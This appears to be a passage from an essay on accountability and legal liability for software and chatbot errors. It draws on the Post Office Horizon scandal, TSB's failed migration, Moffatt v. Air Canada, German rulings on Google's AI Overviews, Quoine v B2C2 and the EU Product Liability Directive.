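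Conventional software has readable code, but that is not enough to produce accountability. The best-known British example is Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The technology company Fujitsu supplied and ran it. The Post Office interpreted its contracts with subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, as requiring them to make up the difference whenever the till held less cash than Horizon showed.

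Some of the shortfalls were not real. In 2015 a subpostmaster took £8,000 in cash to a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, and recorded its arrival. The screen did not clear when she pressed the Enter key, so she kept pressing it, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. It ended up showing £32,000, which made the branch appear to be £24,000 short. An older bug, named after a branch at Callendar Square in Falkirk, could stop one terminal from showing a transfer that another had already recorded, so staff entered it twice. Fujitsu's engineers had found the bug by 2000 and fixed it in 2006.

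More than 900 subpostmasters were prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, most of them by the Post Office itself. Some went to prison, others went bankrupt, became homeless or saw their families break down, and at least seven people died by suicide (Hyde, 2026, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*).

Fujitsu's engineers could often explain Horizon's bugs, and kept a log of known errors. In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches. They wrote in their notes that news of it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. The prosecution did not tell Seema Misra's lawyers about the bug, and a jury convicted the subpostmaster of theft a few weeks after the discussion.

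In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry concluded in 2025 that Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make mistakes, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. Lord Beamish, a longstanding campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money "to defend the indefensible" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

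In Bovens's terms, the accountability relationship was reversed, because the subpostmasters had to explain the shortfalls to the Post Office, which questioned them, judged them and imposed the consequences. They were also the nearest humans in Elish's sense. At least until the courts intervened, the people who could explain the shortfalls had no obligation to explain them to anyone who could use the information.

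### The presumption that computers work

Under English common law, courts presume that a computer "was operating correctly" until someone produces evidence that it was not (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). A defendant can rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system. In the Horizon cases, only the Post Office and Fujitsu had that access.

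The rule used to be the opposite. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 excluded a computer's output unless the party relying on it could show that the computer had worked properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the output inaccurate. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this test in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the commission ignored expert advice.

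It is hard to measure how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to a lesser charge of false accounting, so no court tested the evidence against them. Misra's defence had a computer expert who questioned Horizon in front of the jury, but the expert did not have the record of known bugs. A different presumption would have helped only if it had forced the prosecution to produce that record.

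Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the presumption and required the court to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable if the other side reasonably challenged it. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot read out comparisons with other countries that the minister had sent him. In France, for instance, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols. He added that criminal justice in such countries had "not ground to a halt".

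Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Most of *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026) took effect on 5 October. They did not amend the parts on expert evidence or hearsay, where one might expect a rule about computers. Arbuthnot had already complained that new procedural rules would leave the presumption in place.

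Learned models make the presumption harder to defend. Baroness Kidron told the Lords in the same debate that, in an age of hallucinations and deepfakes, the presumption is untrue and damages trust in the law. Its wording is also a problem, because "the computer was operating correctly" does not imply that its output is true. A chatbot can invent a returns policy while every component works as designed. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption were outdated, because police and courts now use models whose outputs are uncertain by nature.

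Consequences for individuals are only beginning. *Two solicitors linked to Post Office scandal charged with misconduct* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that a regulator referred the pair to a disciplinary tribunal in June 2026. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reports that by October the board that advises on compensation was worried that the legal regulators lacked the powers to investigate the lawyers involved. Other prosecutions have yet to be resolved, including about 100 that a government department brought against subpostmasters over benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support (*‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, Computer Weekly, 2026).

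### TSB's failed migration

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform over a weekend. The data arrived safely, but the platform failed almost at once. Customers could not log in or make payments, and some saw other people's accounts. The problems affected every branch and a large share of the bank's 5.2 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

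This was conventional software too. An independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that the platform ran in two data centres, but that TSB's supplier, SABIS, had tested its performance under load in only one. SABIS was a sister company in the same banking group and relied on dozens of subcontractors, which meant that many organisations shared the work.

Regulators still held both the bank and one of its executives responsible. In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervise British banks, fined TSB £48.65 million. The bank had also paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620.

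British law requires banks to record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, and regulators can punish a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to run that part properly. Abarca's responsibilities included TSB's technology and outsourcing. The PRA found that he had not made sure TSB properly assessed whether SABIS could run the platform. Before the migration, he had relied on SABIS's assurance that everything was ready, although that assurance was based partly on subcontractors' statements about work they only expected to have finished by then.

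| | Horizon | TSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to explain | At first, the subpostmasters | The bank and a named executive |
| Who could question them | The Post Office; later, courts that depended on what it disclosed | Two regulators that could demand documents and interviews |
| Time before an official finding against the organisation | About 20 years from the first installations | Under five years |
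| Consequences | Compensation, quashed convictions and, for individuals, mostly unfinished proceedings | Fines for the bank and the executive, and redress for customers |

People could read the code in both cases, so readable code can't explain the difference. In TSB's case, an outside body had the power to obtain the evidence, and there was a record of who was in charge. The regulators also never had to identify a faulty line of code. They judged how the bank had planned, tested and supervised, and they could ask the same questions about a chatbot whose weights nobody can interpret.

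The comparison is limited because the two failures also looked very different from outside. Millions of people noticed TSB's failure on the same day, and the bank couldn't blame them for it. Horizon's bugs affected one branch at a time, and each looked like theft or carelessness by a particular person. A chatbot's errors are usually more like Horizon's. The chatbot wrongly tells one customer that the returns period is 60 days, nobody else sees the message, and the shop's staff may assume the customer has misremembered.

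### Following a chatbot error up the supply chain

Three companies may be involved in producing that message. The developer makes the model, a platform vendor combines it with search, filters and tools and sells the result as a customer-service product, and the shop deploys it. The customer deals only with the shop, so it makes sense for the shop to answer for the error first. Whether it must also honour the 60 days is a question of liability.

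To answer properly, the shop needs information from the others. Suppose the vendor changed its search program on Monday, and the program stopped finding the returns page. The shop can see that the answers changed, but only the vendor can see why. If the fault is in the way the developer serves the model, as with Anthropic's compiler bug in 2025, the vendor can't see the cause either. A workable division of duties gives each company the part that it controls:

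- the developer tells customers about known weaknesses, changes of model and faults in its service;
- the vendor records what its search, filters and tools did, and warns deployers before it changes them;
- the deployer decides which tasks the chatbot gets, keeps its documents correct, tests the whole system on its own customers' questions and deals with complaints.

Each arrangement that companies use to make this work supplies a different element of accountability, and each can fail on its own.

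| Arrangement | What it supplies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Facts for the explanation | The company deletes them too early or records only what the customer saw |
| Named owners | An actor who has to explain | The owner has the title but not the power to change anything |
| Audit rights | The ability to question a supplier | A small deployer can't negotiate them or lacks the skill to use them |
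| Escalation to a person | A way for the customer to be heard | The person can't see the record or overrule the system |

A useful log contains the conversation, the model and prompt versions, the retrieved documents, every tool call and the results of any filter. Chen and colleagues found that the faulty step is much harder to find without the inputs to each step. The shop also has to keep logs long enough to settle disputes. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, the evidence will be gone when a customer relies on the bot's answer and returns a jacket on day 45. Keeping everything for years would reduce customers' privacy, so the shop might keep ordinary conversations for a little longer than its returns and complaints periods, and disputed ones until the dispute is over.

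Naming an owner works best if that person can also switch the system off. Otherwise the company has only chosen in advance who will take the blame for a failure that person had no power to stop. The standard that regulators applied to Abarca is a sensible safeguard, since they judged whether he had taken reasonable steps and did not punish him just because the platform failed.

Audit rights let a deployer, or its regulator, inspect what a supplier did. For a learned model, a shop would get little from inspecting the weights and more from the supplier's test results, its records of incidents and changes, and the right to run tests of its own. Large banks can insist on such terms, but a shop with ten employees usually has to accept the supplier's standard contract. It can still choose a supplier that keeps full logs and lets customers export them.

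A person who takes over a conversation can consider facts that the system cannot receive. *Responsibility and automated decision making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) makes this point about loans, where a program can use only the kinds of data its designers provided for. It adds that human decision-makers can also be mistaken or biased. Escalation helps most when the employee sees the whole record and has the authority to put things right, because otherwise the customer just gets the same answer from a person.

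### California's right to reach a person

From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to provide that last arrangement, according to the text of the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). These businesses may not present a customer-service chatbot as a human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

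A business must give customers a simple way to ask for a human during regular business hours. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. After that it must try not to keep them on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The deadlines do not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and a business that offers no telephone service doesn't have to start one. Hospitals' communications about health care are exempt, and so are consumer reporting agencies, which supply the credit files behind many refusals.

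The duty falls on the business that serves the customer, whoever built the chatbot. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each unanswered request is a separate violation, 1,000 of them could cost a business almost $10 million, but if a whole period of poor service is a single violation, the penalty is trivial for a company of this size. A business also meets the good-faith test if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance.

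California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill that became this law, says of such chatbots that "everybody hates them". Its evidence includes a survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. A company ran the survey itself, so the figure is only a rough guide. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union whose members include call-centre staff with jobs at stake, sponsored the bill. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) makes the stronger case that endless automated replies do particular harm in disputes over transactions and debts.

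CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of businesses about an earlier draft, objected that time limits would rush employees into mistakes and compromise data security. It also opposed a requirement to offer telephone support. The legislature dropped that requirement from the final text, extended the time limit from 5 minutes to 15, and removed a duty to run a complaints process for customers who could not get through.

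According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the handoff into their products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This pricing change may matter as much as the law, since it removes one reason for a deployer to keep customers with the bot.

AB 1609 gives the customer a conversation with an employee, but it doesn't require the employee to explain the chatbot's answer, see the log or have the power to reverse a decision. A business can comply fully while its chatbot goes on stating policies that don't exist. In Bovens's terms, the business is accountable to a prosecutor for the customer's wait, but it isn't accountable to anyone for the chatbot's error.

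### What financial regulators expect

Banks and insurers face stricter demands, largely because regulators apply rules they wrote for other technology. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it does not plan special rules for AI. It relies on its system for holding named senior managers accountable and on its Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank therefore can't excuse a chatbot's wrong answer about a fee by showing that a vendor supplied the model.

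The PRA's principles for managing model risk, in force since May 2024, apply to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA expects these banks to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk, have people independent of the builders check them, and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole process. The principles also cover AI and models bought from outside, which a bank must understand well enough to justify using.

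The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, leaves a financial firm fully responsible for its obligations when it uses an outside technology provider. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its regulators rights to inspect and audit the provider. A chatbot that handles payments or blocks stolen cards might support such a function, but one that only gives opening hours is unlikely to.

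None of this settles how much a senior manager has to know about a model that its own developer can't fully explain. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on what it expects of managers when AI harms customers. TSB's case suggests that managers need, at a minimum, enough evidence to support a supplier's assurance. Abarca accepted one without it, and a manager who relies on a vendor's published accuracy figure, without trying the chatbot on the bank's own products and customers' questions, would be making much the same mistake.

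## Who is liable for the customer's loss

A fine on a company does not repay a customer who lost money by relying on its chatbot. To get the money back, the customer has to show that someone is liable. In the main cases so far, claimants have not needed to explain why the model gave the wrong answer. If they had to, few customers could win, since even the developer may not know why. The company may need an explanation more, to defend itself or to recover its payout from a supplier or an insurer.

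### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests made after the trip.

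Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars to fly out and $845.38 to fly back. An employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the two had discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied within a week and spent months asking for the refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the bot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

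The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Moffatt had to show that each was more likely than not to be true.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The bot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page |
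| Air Canada gave it negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

None of these elements requires the customer to know how the bot works. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, said this amounted to claiming that the bot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a phrase people often wrongly attribute to the airline. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page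 or from a chatbot.

The finding of carelessness is less well supported. Air Canada gave no evidence of how it had built or tested the bot, so Rivers had nothing to weigh against the wrong answer. A company that could show thorough testing, a very low error rate and quick corrections might persuade another tribunal that it had taken reasonable care, even though the answer was false. Moffatt could win without knowing what caused the error, but the airline might have defended itself better if it had known the cause and explained it.

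Air Canada also relied on contract terms without producing them, so that defence failed. It disputed the size of the claim but did not say what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference, which means assuming that a party has held back evidence because it would not help its case, and accepted the figure of $380.

The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the two flights would have cost at the lower fare, including taxes and charges. Rivers calculated this as $650.88, which was $20 too low because of two $10 arithmetic errors. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total Air Canada had to pay to $812.02.

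Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but it has little formal authority. The tribunal that decided it handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind the courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about companies' pre-programmed tools.

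Air Canada's bot may have chosen from replies that staff had written, as many support bots still did when Moffatt used it, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the bot's nature, and the decision never mentions artificial intelligence. If an employee wrote the false sentence, the fault was an ordinary mistake in a text, like an outdated policy page. Under Rivers's reasoning, the result would be the same either way. The case is therefore a good example of a tribunal treating both kinds of software alike, but it shows little about what would happen if a carefully tested language model invented a policy.

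In some countries a customer may not have to prove carelessness. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy. A trader that breaks the term is liable however well it tested its bot. But other information given on the same occasion can qualify the term, so a British airline might argue that the link to the correct page qualified what its bot said.

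### Google's AI Overviews in Munich and Berlin

A bot's false statement can also harm people who never used it. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. An AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, appeared above the search results. It began by stating that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, then described subscription traps and frequent name changes. The overview had confused the publisher and a related company with other businesses. It cited a law firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor the related company.

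In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information and so should be liable only after someone told it about an obvious violation of the law. German courts apply roughly that rule to ordinary search results. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made connections that none of its sources contained. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

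Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observes that the theory of liability was unusual, although the false claim was ordinary. One of the judges' reasons was that the publishers would otherwise have had a gap in their protection. They could not sue the websites the overview drew on, because those websites had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have had to stop a false claim that took some research to disprove.

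The judges asked whether Google could have caught the mistake, not why the model had confused the companies. They concluded that Google could at least have compared the overview with its sources, which does not require understanding the model's weights. They also considered whether the duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice.

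By the time of the hearing, the same search produced a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google argued that this removed the risk of repetition. The judges disagreed because its algorithms might produce the old claims again, and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. *KI Flash* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, attributes their view to the "black box" character of AI. That is only part of the explanation, because German law would normally expect such an undertaking even from a newspaper that had deleted the false sentence.

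The publishers sought an injunction, which does not require proof of fault under German law. A claim for damages over a false statement generally does, so they would have had more to prove if they had asked for money.

Four days later, a Berlin court refused to order Google to stop naming certain perfumes in its AI answers. LG Berlin II (2026) was a trade mark case with no false statement in dispute, although The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reported it as the opposite conclusion. A perfume seller had objected that the answers listed cheaper imitations of its brands. Under EU law, Google would have infringed the trade marks only if it had used them in its own commercial communication and could direct how they appeared. The judges decided that users would see the answers as a new format for search results, and that Google had no decisive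 influence on their content.

SKW Schwarz argues that the rulings need not conflict, since the Berlin answers mostly repeated what the linked pages contained and the Munich overview went beyond them. This reasonably reconciles the results, but the two courts still describe Google's control differently. The Munich court held Google responsible for what its algorithms produced because it had influence over them. In the Berlin court's view, the content depended on what other people had published and which patterns the AI recognised. If other courts extended the Berlin view to false statements, a company could escape liability because it cannot steer its own system's answers.

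Neither decision settles the matter for Germany. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reported in July 2026 that Google would appeal the ruling, so a higher court may still reject the Munich court's reasoning. The outcome may matter less to an ordinary shop than to Google, because a shop's chatbot answers questions about the shop's own policy, and the shop can hardly claim to be passing on what strangers have published.

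### Treating the chatbot as the company's agent

*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes a general rule that the law should treat an AI system as an agent of whoever deploys it. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf. A company is bound when its human agent signs a contract in its name, and it is liable when its writers publish something false and harmful. Schneier and Sanders argue that excusing the company when software does the same work would reward it for replacing people with a less reliable system, and would let it honour the bot's statements only when they suited it.

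This analogy fits the customer's position well, because a customer who is misinformed by a shop assistant does not have to find out whether the assistant was tired, badly trained or guessing. The law of agency can also limit the company's exposure. An agent can generally bind the principal only within the authority it has, or that the principal has led others to believe it has. A customer could reasonably believe that a support bot may state the returns period, but not that it may sell the company's offices.

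A chatbot is not a legal person, though, so it cannot strictly be an agent. It cannot owe duties to the company, and the company cannot sue it for exceeding its instructions. Rivers avoided this difficulty by treating the bot as part of Air Canada's website. Both approaches make the same company liable for a false statement. Agency is more useful when the system can act, for example by placing orders or changing a customer's payment plan.

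Many people object that such liability would end useful services. Techdirt suggests that Google could remove its overviews from Germany, but that a company whose whole product is a chatbot might have to leave any country that followed the Munich court. MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* predicts that developers would instead restrict their models, starting with some of the information users find most useful. Schneier and Sanders accept that some services may not survive: "We're OK with this outcome." They estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower.

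How serious the objection is depends on the size of the possible losses. Suppose a shop's bot handles 100,000 conversations a month and invents a policy in 1% of them. If a tenth of those customers lose an average of $40 by relying on it, the shop owes

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × $40 = $4,000

or 4 cents per conversation. That is unlikely to make the bot more expensive than human staff. Google writes about everyone, and one false accusation can ruin a business, so its possible losses are much harder to limit. In the Munich case, Google's lawyers raised the danger that liability would make AI search impossible, but the judges found that they had not substantiated it.

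Flyingpenguin's *Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?* also criticizes Schneier and Sanders, arguing that they never define what counts as fault and that most of the harms are too small and frequent for courts to hear. Moffatt's experience supports the second point, since it took 15 months to obtain $812, and most people would give up. A right to compensation therefore has limited value unless the company pays simple claims without a dispute.

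ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an alternative no-fault scheme that compensates people harmed by AI agents without deciding who was to blame. Such a scheme could pay quickly even if nobody found the cause, but it would give companies less reason to prevent errors unless those with more claims had to contribute more.

### Contracts that programs make

Liability is harder to decide when programs make contracts with each other and one side wants to withdraw. The leading case, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), involved only conventional software.

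Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and the offers gradually disappeared. Six days later, Quoine's system wrongly calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

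The offers it accepted came from B2C2, a trading company. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written most of B2C2's software, had given the software a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it would still have a price to use if the market was empty. The usual price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the usual price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

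Quoine lost even though it could explain exactly what had gone wrong. It relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party who was mistaken about a term of the contract if the other side knew of the mistake. Most of the judges held that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work rather than about a term. They then considered what would follow if the mistake had been about a term.

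A program cannot know that someone is mistaken, so the judges looked at what its programmer knew. They asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only a mistaken person would accept it, and intending to take advantage of the mistake. The evidence did not show that Boonen knew this, which would have required foreseeing "a perfect storm of events", beginning with Quoine's forgotten update.

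This approach depends on the software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* quotes the trial judge, who wrote that such programs "have no mind of their own" and do only what people have programmed them to do. The programmer's state of mind is then a fair substitute for a human trader's. Dhanoa, who has written about the case, thinks both courts reached the right result.

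Substituting the builders' knowledge for the buyer's works less well when the system is a learned model. Suppose a company uses one to buy office equipment, and a supplier's website lists a $900 laptop for $9 by mistake. The model orders 500. A human buyer would have realised the price was wrong, so the supplier could probably have escaped the contract. But the model's developer never thought about laptops, and nobody at the company saw the order. If only the builders' knowledge counts, the company can keep the laptops at $9 each.

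One replacement is what the deployer knew while the system was running. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* notes that the appeal judges extended the relevant period beyond the time of programming, up to the formation of the contract. The company's instructions to the model, its alerts and any similar earlier orders would then be evidence. This could reward companies for not checking their systems, although the court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge.

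A record of the model's reasoning might also help. If the record includes a note that $9 looks like a mistake and the model orders anyway, a court could attribute that knowledge to the company. But written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer, so a missing note would prove little.

A better replacement would be to ask what a reasonable person would have realised on seeing the same offer. Jonathan Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, favoured a similar approach even for deterministic programs. Under this test, nobody would have to look inside the model or find its programmer, and the laptop order would fail. Companies would lose some certainty, because a court could undo a trade even when both programs had worked as designed. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses how the doctrine should apply to non-deterministic systems when no human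 is involved, but no appeal court in Singapore has settled the point.

A person who knows that a company does not intend its bot's absurd offer is unlikely to be able to enforce it. In December 2023, a user got a chatbot at a Chevrolet dealership in California to agree to sell a new car for $1. The user plainly knew that the dealer did not intend this, so a claim to the car would almost certainly have failed. Moffatt had no similar reason to doubt the 90-day application period given by Air Canada's chatbot.

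### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law now directly addresses the problem of unexplained errors, but mostly for other kinds of harm. EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under both the old and new rules, manufacturers are liable for damage caused by their defective products even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

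Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server. This includes AI systems and conventional programs, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does the maker of a defective component, such as a model inside someone else's product.

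The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, which could be impossible if the cause lies in a model's weights. The directive eases this burden in several steps. Suppose a heating company's AI support agent remotely changes a customer's boiler settings, and the boiler overheats and damages the kitchen.

1. The customer presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the chat and a repairer's report.
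2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, for example the trace of the agent's tool calls. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the company does disclose the evidence, but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect or its connection with the damage is likely. The court then presumes whichever of these the customer could not prove.
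5. The company can rebut either presumption.

These presumptions are in Article 10 of the directive. Its introductory text gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why it makes proof difficult. The company therefore bears much of the risk that nobody can find the cause. It has a good defence if it can show, by replaying the trace, that the boiler would also have overheated under the old settings.

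However, the directive provides compensation only for certain kinds of damage, which do not include most of what goes wrong in customer service. Article 6 lists death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and damage to the defective product itself. The introductory text also rules out claims for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination.

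| What happens to the customer | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A bot promises 60 days for returns, and the shop refuses the jacket on day 45 | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A fraud model wrongly refuses a refund | No, for the same reason |
| A lending model discriminates against an applicant | No, other laws apply |
| A support agent deletes a customer's family photographs | Yes, if a defect in the software caused it |
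| A support agent deletes a company's sales records | No, the data is for professional use |
| A support agent's change to a boiler damages a private kitchen | Yes, if a defect in the software caused it |
| A bot gives dangerous advice about cleaning products, and the customer is injured | Uncertain |

Financial losses count if they result from damage on the list, such as earnings lost through an injury. Moffatt's loss did not result from such damage, so the directive would not have helped.

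The last row is uncertain because the directive treats software as a product but not information. In 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a reader was injured after following advice in an Austrian newspaper to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the error lay in the advice and not in the physical paper. A company could argue that a chatbot's false answer is also information. The customer could reply that the software's purpose is to produce reliable answers, so it is defective if it produces dangerous ones. The customer has the better argument because the software generates the answer, whereas the paper only carried the advice, but courts have not yet decided the question.

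The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Customers with purely financial losses therefore depend on national law about contracts, misleading statements and negligence. In most of those claims they will not need to explain how the model works, but they will have to prove their case without the directive's proposed rules on evidence.

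### Recovering the money from the vendor

Once a shop has compensated its customers, it may want to recover the money from the platform vendor that sold it the chatbot, or from the developer of the model. The customer could hold the shop to the chatbot's answer whatever had caused the error, but the shop must show that its supplier broke a promise or a legal duty, and that this led to the loss.

Suppose the bot told customers that they had 60 days. If the shop left an old page online, it has no claim against anyone. If the vendor changed its search program and the correct page no longer appeared, the vendor may be responsible. If the right page was in the prompt and the model ignored it, the vendor and the developer may blame each other, and both may argue that language models are known to make mistakes. A replay with the old search program could help settle who is responsible, but the vendor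 may be the only company able to run one.

Even a shop that proves the cause may recover little. Besides disclaiming responsibility for errors, many software contracts exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. They also cap the supplier's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the shop pays $500 a month, and 400 customers each cost it $45 because of the wrong answer. Its loss is $18,000, but the cap is

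12 × $500 = $6,000

so the shop bears at least two thirds of the loss, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. Some suppliers of AI models promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but such a promise does not cover a false answer about refunds.

Large companies can negotiate higher liability caps and better promises from the vendor. The vendor probably won't promise that the model will never make a mistake. The deployer would do better to ask for duties it can check, such as a maximum error rate on an agreed set of questions, along with logs and notice of changes. If the vendor breaches one of these duties, the deployer has a much simpler claim, although it may still have to show that the breach caused its loss. Agreeing in advance on a payment for each breach would remove that step.

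Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* considers who is to blame if an AI system misrepresents the intentions of the company using it and nobody can sue the developer. If a contract prevents recovery from the developer, the deployer pays in practice. The deployer then has a reason to test the system and limit what it can do, but the developer, often the only party able to correct the model, has less incentive to do so.

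Sometimes the person harmed can sue the vendor directly, and the liability cap in the vendor's contract with the deployer does not limit that claim. FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II* describes Mobley v. Workday, a US case about software that screens job applicants. The court allowed discrimination claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Its reasoning depends on employment law, and it is unclear whether it would apply to a vendor whose system refuses refunds for a shop.

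### Insurers' AI exclusions

Insurance may cover what a company cannot recover from the vendor, but whether any policy applies can depend on what caused the error. General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and certain claims such as defamation, so it would not normally pay for a chatbot's false promise of a refund. Professional liability insurance covers some financial losses from mistakes in a company's services, while cyber insurance mostly covers attacks and failures of computer systems.

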